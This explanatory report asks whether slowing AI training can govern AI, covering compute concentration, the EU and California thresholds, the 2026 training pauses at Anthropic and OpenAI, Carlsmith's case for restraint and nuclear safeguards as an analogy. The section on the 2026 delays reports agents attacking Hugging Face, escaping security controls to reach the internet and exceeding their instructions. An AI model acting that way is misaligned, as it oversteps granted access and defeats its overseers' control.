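# Can AI Be Governed by Slowing One Stage of Its Development?

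## The stages of AI development and who controls them

Companies make artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. Researchers work out algorithms, chip makers and cloud companies supply the hardware, and a developer trains a model, tests it, uses it internally and releases it to others, who adapt and use it. Governments worry about risks including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. Some proposals for managing these risks would restrict only one stage, usually the training of the largest models, because few companies can do it and it needs scarce hardware. Arguments for and against such a restriction start from how the stages fit together and how many actors are involved in each.

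Most of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far.

### From research to a trained model

Development begins with research on algorithms, which covers how to arrange a neural network, which data to give it, and how to get the same result with fewer operations. Anyone with a computer can do this research at small scale. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Stanford University count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Many of those projects must be small applications with no bearing on frontier AI, and the leading companies guard the methods that matter there. For example, METR, an organization that assesses risks from AI, had unusually wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration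 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

The next stage is hardware. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips had passed the computing power of 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that is the usual yardstick. Running these chips takes more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

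The companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their share is growing and may become much larger within a few years.

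With hardware in place, a developer can start pre-training, the first and usually the largest training step. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast amount of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's published estimate. Some laws impose duties on developers once a model's training compute passes a fixed amount, known as a compute threshold.

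Developers judge the result of pre-training by the model's loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes pre-training loss as a measure of how well a raw pre-trained model can compress the information in text. To calculate it, researchers take text that the model has not seen, record the probability *p* that the model gave each actual next token, and average −ln *p* over all the tokens. A lower loss is better. Perplexity conveys the same information and equals *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

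Loss falls predictably as compute and data grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so it matters to business plans as well as to research. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that scaling laws let companies roughly forecast what a larger run will yield before they pay for it, and that they gave regulators a small set of large, visible companies to watch.

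Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. The list stops in mid-2025 and leaves out 22 other models that might qualify, so 12 is a minimum for late 2026. The estimates are also rough. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when the group checked it. A developer that has passed 10^25 FLOP once is not necessarily at the frontier now. Epoch AI's comparison of leading developers' computing capacity covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

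A single training run can cost less than one might infer from these numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The research program around the runs costs more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Yet most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and some took far less, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*,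 2026). A newcomer who could pay for one such run would still lack the years of experiments from which Anthropic learned how to do it.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a capable assistant or agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps). Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever earned a high score. According to Kaplan, this is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code, and pre-training loss does not depend on it. Post-training has become more important and more expensive since late 2024, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many more actors can do post-training than pre-training, since anyone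 with a copy of a pre-trained model can train it further on modest hardware. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, strong model, lowers the cost further by copying some of the strong model's abilities without repeating the research behind them.

### From a trained model to its users

Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to make weapons. While the model remains private, only the developer and outsiders it gives access to can run these tests. Goemans and colleagues stress that even thorough testing is limited, because a developer cannot foresee every tool, procedure or dataset that later users will combine with its model.

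A developer's own staff may already be using a model before its release. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company sold at the time. OpenAI's comparable chart also includes an unreleased model from November. The most capable models at that point therefore had no outside users, and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

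When a company releases a model, it can sell access or publish the weights. If it sells access, the model stays on servers that the company owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can monitor those requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies once they are in circulation. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen family, had released more than 460 open models, with more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's open models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times.

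Other programmers then adapt the open model. They may fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further for a narrower purpose, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. The main public collection of such models is on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. The site had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Its count of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, an average increase of more than 2,000 a day (theCUBE Research, *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, 2026).

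Alibaba's Qwen models have 151,448 adapted versions and gain about 180 to 210 more each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000. The two figures may count different things, and the lower one is safer to use because it comes from the site that hosts the files. Google's models are second with 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt copies of other developers' models, is third, ahead of Meta.

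A model can be adapted without changing its weights. A programmer can connect it to tools, or write software that has several copies check one another's work. Such software around a model is called a scaffold. Building a good one takes skill and some computing power, but Goemans and colleagues point to groups with few resources that have done it, and once the method is public, anyone can copy it.

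The last stage is inference, the everyday use of a trained model to produce answers or actions. It takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. At that rate, Llama 3.1-405B would have to process about 47 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. One answer therefore takes very little compute compared with a training run, which is why many people can use models that few can make. Nobody keeps a full register of users, but there are at least hundreds of millions.

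| Stage | Who can do it, with the latest count | What it costs | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm research | Very many at small scale: over 5 million AI-related GitHub projects (late 2025). Few at frontier scale | From almost nothing to billions of dollars a year | Open Source Initiative |
| Chips and data centers | 5 chip companies in the main dataset; 5 companies own 71% of capacity (end of 2025) | Tens of billions of dollars a year for one large tenant | Epoch AI |
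| Pre-training of large models | At least 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP (mid-2025) | Tens of millions of dollars for some single runs; billions a year for the research around them | Epoch AI |
| Post-training | Frontier developers on their own models; anyone with suitable hardware on open ones | From modest sums to a large and growing expense at the frontier | No count |
| Testing before release | The developer and the outsiders it admits | Staff time and inference | No count |
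| Internal use | The developer alone: 3 unreleased models at Anthropic (August to November 2026) | Inference on the developer's own or rented chips | 机器之心 |
| Release | The developer. Alibaba alone has published over 460 open models (August 2026) | Serving costs for paid access; little for publishing weights | Fortune |
| Adaptation | 2.96 million public model repositories (August 2026) | Often low | theCUBE Research |
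| Everyday use | Hundreds of millions of people at least | Free, or a fee | No full count |

### Three senses of "diffuse"

People who doubt that one restriction can work often say that AI is already spread over too many actors. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean know-how, finished models or the use of those models.

Some know-how is widely shared. Textbook methods and millions of code projects are public, and published scaffolds spread freely. The best training recipes are not public, as Anthropic's redactions show, though they may spread as staff change employers or rivals rediscover them. Caputo expected this kind of spread to increase if progress depended less on ever-larger pre-training runs, because more companies could then pursue more routes to the frontier.

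Finished models are widely held only where developers have published the weights. No one can control the copies of Qwen, whereas only Anthropic and the cloud providers that rent it chips held its November model. The number of repositories overstates the spread in one respect, because a hundred thousand adapted versions of Qwen all descend from a few hundred models made by Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped publishing, people could keep altering the existing versions, but they would have no stronger Qwen to start from.

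Use is the most diffuse stage, but how hard it is to control depends more on where the model runs than on how many people use it. A company can cut off any of the hundred million people who use a model through its servers, but no intermediary can cut off even a thousand people who run an open model on their own machines.

### How later stages feed back into earlier ones

AI development runs from research to use, but the later stages also supply money and data to the earlier ones. Epoch AI notes that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing capacity faster than the world as a whole, so customers help pay for the next round of training. Competitors can also train their own models on the outputs of a released model, a practice called distillation.

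The most direct link between the stages is that AI models now do part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and works faster as a result, though its systems cannot yet design their own successors unaided. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its products, but it has also proposed ways for outsiders to check its claims. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the share of research that AI performs among the quantities to track. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system called "Model 2." On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for the company's Mythos Preview, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It is harder to say how much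 models with such scores speed up real research, and METR reported that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to read much of the evidence.

This feedback matters for any attempt to slow a single stage. A developer that may not begin a larger training run still has its present models and can use them to develop better algorithms, post-training or scaffolds. But slowing training might equally slow the other stages, since every adapted version and every automated researcher starts from a trained model. Evidence about each stage is needed to judge which effect is stronger, and whether a restriction at one stage can control risks that arise across all of them.

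## What slowing the training stage means, and the argument for it

Slowing AI training can mean four different things. A pause stops large training runs for a set time. A cap forbids runs above a certain size for as long as the rule lasts. A compute threshold, as current laws use it, gives developers extra duties once a model passes a set amount of training compute, but lets them carry on training. A delay is a developer's own decision to train later than it had planned.

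### Pauses, caps and thresholds

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Existing models would have stayed in use, and work on smaller ones could have continued.

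No leading lab paused in response. The request was also hard to apply, because nobody can check before a training run whether the resulting model will be "more powerful than GPT-4." OpenAI had not even disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it might have honored a six-month pause with little change to its plans.

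Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control more capable ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that slowing down is now worthwhile. A pause in 2023 would have stopped his company too, so he is not a neutral judge, but his point about research is plausible. It applies less well to laws and inspection methods, which governments could have started on without better models. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools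 to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

A cap has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their treaty, which the United States and China would lead, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP or spend more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, used 38 times the training limit. People could keep using existing models, but frontier developers could no longer train new ones at anything like their present scale.

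Governments would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single cluster small enough to go unregistered could not break the cap in any useful time. The treaty would also prohibit some research on algorithms, since better algorithms would let developers achieve more with the compute that remained legal.

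A cap could be set at a level of pre-training loss instead of an amount of compute. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. To enforce such a cap on ability at the training stage, an overseer would need some way to predict a model's ability before training.

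The compute thresholds now in force do not directly slow any stage of AI development. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Unless the developer contests this, it must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers that neglect them. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which would be a restriction at the release stage.

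California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers of such models must publish a report with each new release and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million. Neither law requires developers to get permission to train, though testing and documentation may take some time. California's threshold may already miss models close to the frontier, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure.

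### The delays of 2026

Anthropic once promised that if its AI reached a certain level of capability, the company would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Yet within months both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some training without any law requiring it.

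The first halts followed incidents in which the companies' own agents got out of control. In July the public learned that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. When it described the pause in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic, which disclosed three incidents of its own in July, temporarily stopped some training and some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

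OpenAI paused training again in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained access to the internet. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suspended evaluations of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools.

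The halt ended about a week after the announcement. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had by then tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training.

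During the same halt, OpenAI postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once OpenAI weighed that persistence against unauthorized behavior. Delaying the release kept the model from customers but did not by itself prevent OpenAI's staff from using it or training it further.

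On November 30, Amodei announced a longer delay at Anthropic, though no incident had prompted it. The company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches human values and intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

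Anthropic and OpenAI both told the public that they had slowed training, but they restricted different parts of it. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model and kept its current models on sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay does not cover the rest of the company's research and development. Anthropic can therefore continue post-training the models it already has, including the unreleased ones. It can also use them in its research, although it has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning runs in August and restarted reinforcement learning in October.

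According to ABC News, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading US developers usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But six weeks is short compared with the work to be done. In September he had written that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year. Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

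Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he does want a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, which would work as a ban for a developer that failed to make those improvements.

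### Why training rather than another stage

Proposals concentrate on training because it depends on hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) set out this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified four properties that make compute a practical point of control:

- Large amounts of it are detectable. A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. The site would draw tens of megawatts and need a large cooling plant, which a power company or a satellite operator would notice.
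- It is excludable, meaning that someone can deny others access to it. A manufacturer can refuse to sell chips and a cloud company can close an account. Nobody can take back an algorithm that others have already copied.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and multiply their speed by the hours they ran. No comparable unit exists for the skill of a research team.
- Few companies supply it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features.

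Governments could use these properties to learn who is developing what, to direct resources toward safer projects, or to enforce a ban. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such measures could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

All four properties belong to chips, and companies use the same chips to serve customers, so restricting training in particular needs a further argument. One argument is that training usually concentrates compute. The chips in a run must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, so developers link them with very fast connections, while inference can be split into small jobs that run almost anywhere. Training also happens before the model is copied, so during a run one company holds the only version.

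It is easier to find a data center, though, than to learn what its chips are computing. The 29,000 H100s in the example are about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026. From outside, a site used to train a model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. To enforce a cap, inspectors would need access to the site, reliable records of use, or chips that report their own activity. A lower cap is harder to enforce because a developer can exceed it with fewer chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow, needs only about 290 H100s over the same 100 days, and those could fit in one room.

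### The argument in six premises

Advocates of a restriction at the training stage rarely set out everything they assume. Their argument needs six premises:

1. Dangerous abilities require large training runs.
2. Overseers can see those runs and stop them.
3. Developers under the restriction cannot make up the loss at other stages, for example through better post-training or algorithms.
4. Other developers do not fill the gap.
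5. Later catch-up does not cancel the delay.
6. The harms that matter depend on new frontier models.

If all six premises are true, slowing large training runs postpones dangerous abilities and the harms that would follow. The evidence for premise 1 starts with scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training compute grows. But a lower loss is not itself a dangerous ability, and a developer with better methods may reach the same ability with less compute. Premise 2 matters most for a pause or a cap. It matters less when a developer delays its own run, because outsiders then need to see the run only to check that the developer is keeping its word. Premise 6 limits what any restriction on new models can achieve, because such a restriction does nothing about a criminal who already has a sufficiently capable model.

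Premises 3 and 4 can also be partly true, and the resulting delay is simple to calculate. Suppose a rule delays the leading developer's next large training run by *D* months. The developer recovers a share *s* of that time by working harder at other stages. Its nearest unrestricted rival is *g* months behind. The rule then delays the first model with the dangerous ability by *D* × (1 − *s*) months or *g* months, whichever is smaller.

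A one-year delay might therefore postpone the dangerous ability by much less than a year. If the developer recovers half the time and its rival is four months behind, the ability arrives only four months late. Extending the delay to two years would not help, because the rival would still reach the ability after four months. Applying the rule to that rival as well would help if the next unrestricted developer is further behind. On Amodei's figures, *g* is at most a few months if a single US company slows down, and perhaps six to 12 months if every US company does.

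Premise 5 concerns what happens once the restriction ends. Chips, data and research ideas may have accumulated in the meantime, and a developer that can now use them all may advance faster than before. In the example, the first dangerous ability would still have come four months late, but the next one might arrive on its original date. Even then, people would have had four months to prepare. How much that helps depends on how they used the time, which is why Amodei emphasizes that question so strongly.

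### Preventing, delaying and gaining sight

How strongly the premises must hold depends on the goal. They must hold almost without exception to prevent a capability, but a policy meant only to delay it can tolerate partial failures. Several of the premises hardly matter if the goal is to let governments see what developers are building.

| Premise | To prevent a capability | To delay it | To gain sight of it |
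|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous abilities require large runs | No cheaper route may exist or appear later | Cheaper routes must take longer | Large runs need only be a fair sign of which models deserve scrutiny |
| 2. Overseers can see and stop the runs | Every such run, worldwide | Most runs by the leading developers | Seeing is enough |
| 3. Developers cannot make up the loss | They must fall short of the capability for good | They must recover less than the full delay | Little needed, unless developers change methods to avoid notice |
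| 4. Others do not fill the gap | No actor may do so | Others must be some way behind | Not needed, but unreported developers stay out of sight |
| 5. Catch-up does not cancel the delay | The restriction must never lapse, or the danger must pass first | Some of the delay must last, or people must use the time well | Not needed |
| 6. Harms depend on new frontier models | True of the harms in question | True of the harms in question | True of some serious harms |

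The treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to prevent superintelligence at least until developers know how to build it safely, which is why it covers such small clusters and also restricts research. Anthropic wants a delay, as did the 2023 signatories, though they hoped it would lead to lasting rules. The laws in Europe and California mostly let governments see what developers are doing.

Critics and supporters can easily argue past each other because evidence about one policy may not apply to another. If a critic shows that a Chinese company would reach some ability nine months after an American one, a US restriction could not prevent the ability, but it might still delay it by several months, and the case for reporting duties would be unaffected. A supporter can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a compute threshold that picks out the right companies for reporting would also work for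 a ban. The ban could fail because it gives developers a much stronger reason to evade it.

Detecting a dangerous model helps only if someone is able and willing to act on the information. The European Commission has some power to act once a company offers a model for sale. Under SB 53, California officials receive reports and can seek penalties for violations, but they have no general power to stop a model because they think it is dangerous.

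### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, argues that slowing down would often be desirable if it worked. He makes this argument in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His main concern is that humans could lose control of superintelligent systems. Developers must learn enough to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it, and this takes time. If they have too little time for any generation, the result could be human extinction. AI systems may do most of the safety research, but they will need time too.

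Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that such a scenario is realistic but still rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die in it. His argument supports developing the ability to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes," more strongly than it supports slowing down immediately. He considers national regulation a natural first step. He thinks a company that puts everyone's life at risk should have to justify its safety at least as thoroughly as the operators of nuclear plants and airlines do now.

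A common objection is that competitors will rush ahead regardless, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that AI has this structure, and gives an example with invented numbers. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If both go slowly, the resulting world order is also somewhere between the ones the two countries would have chosen.

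If extinction has a value of 0, a world led by your own country 1, and a world led by the rival *v*, then rushing while the rival goes slowly is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Going slowly too is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, if the compromise lies exactly halfway, and this is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above about 0.11. In that case, rushing is better only if your country considers a world led by the rival almost worthless. But if the rival rushes, your country does better to rush as well. Both sides going slowly and both rushing are stable outcomes, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

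The example depends heavily on how much a slowdown reduces the risk. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 40%, *v* would have to exceed about 0.67, and many governments might prefer to race. Carlsmith's reply to the prisoner's dilemma therefore works only if slowing down reduces the risk substantially. Whether a restriction on training would do so depends on the six premises.

A government that does not believe in the danger is not in a stag hunt, because it will rush no matter what its rival does. Carlsmith accepts that such a government would not even want an agreement in which both slow down. President Donald Trump may be close to this position. In September 2026 he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes," Condon reports.

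A single company can act without any agreement. Carlsmith describes a developer "burning a lead," which means using its advantage over competitors to do safety work, and Anthropic's six weeks fit that description. This gives the developer only as much time as its lead allows. A developer could also stop competing, but the dangers from the remaining companies would continue. For these reasons he thinks collective restraint is necessary, and he expects it to be hardest between countries, where no government has authority over the others.

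Carlsmith sees several ways international restraint could do more harm than good. It might concentrate power over AI in a few hands or cede an advantage to authoritarian states. Badly designed rules could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He also worries about an overhang, in which potential for progress builds up unused during a restriction and the resulting advances could later reach a society that has not adapted to them.

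Safety research creates another difficulty, because a complete shutdown would stop much of the alignment research for which people wanted the time. If governments let some researchers continue, they must decide who may work with the most capable systems, and those people could gain a great deal of power. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to make restraint possible, and thinks even limited or temporary success would help. He thinks compute gives governments leverage, but he means the chips that companies use for research and inference as well as for training. He also concedes that the available options could do more harm than good, even if misaligned AI still poses a significant risk.

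## Other technologies restricted at one stage

A stage of development is a chokepoint if everyone must pass through it, few actors control it, and outsiders can observe and block it. Supporters of restricting AI training believe large training runs fit this description. Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons, methamphetamine, encryption software and research on dangerous viruses at a single stage. Controls on nuclear material have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low for more than fifty years, but a crackdown on methamphetamine ingredients lost most of its effect within 18 months.

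### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, so a state must concentrate that isotope in an enrichment plant. To get plutonium, a state must run a reactor and separate the plutonium from the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that one bomb takes about 25 kg of the uranium isotope or 8 kg of plutonium.

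Governments began controlling nuclear material after failing to control knowledge. In 1946 the United States banned sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy, hoping to keep its monopoly. But Soviet spies had already penetrated the wartime bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that such leaks cannot be undone and that determined researchers could have reached the same result without theft.

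A plan for international control failed too. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations after the war, an international organization would have owned the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

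States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the declared accounts, check the layout of each plant and keep the plant under surveillance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under these safeguards, and no state that had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the treaty.

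Some members tried to get around the safeguards by building secret plants. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. IAEA inspectors failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to a bomb, which led governments to strengthen the system in the late 1990s. Under an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit a much wider range of sites, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but few states have tested it. Evaluations under it are also slow, and in 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared material or activities.

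India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Inspectors discovered that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but diplomacy failed, and the country withdrew from the treaty several years before it had a bomb. The safeguards have therefore always depended on other measures. Intelligence agencies tell inspectors about secret sites, governments put pressure on violators, and some use force. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria years before the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

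President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Dozens of other states could have built nuclear weapons but did not. Safeguards don't fully explain this, since many countries had powerful allies to protect them and may never have wanted a bomb.

Large training runs, like nuclear programs, need scarce equipment from a few suppliers. Baker thinks states could verify rules on such runs with no more difficulty than they overcame in nuclear arms control. First, though, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing company secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspectors, for example, covered only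 research reactors at first.

However, uranium is easier to judge than computation. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 3% to 5%, while weapons need around 90%, so an inspector can tell from a sample whether a plant has enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement for predicting harmful outcomes.

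Each bomb also uses up its own uranium or plutonium, so a state that secretly makes enough for one bomb must repeat the work for the next. A developer that secretly trains one dangerous model can copy it at almost no cost, and so can anyone who steals it. Controls on training would therefore need a lower failure rate than nuclear safeguards to give the same protection. Hatz considers the nuclear comparison useful even where it does not hold, because knowing why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI helps governments avoid copying it.

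### Encryption software

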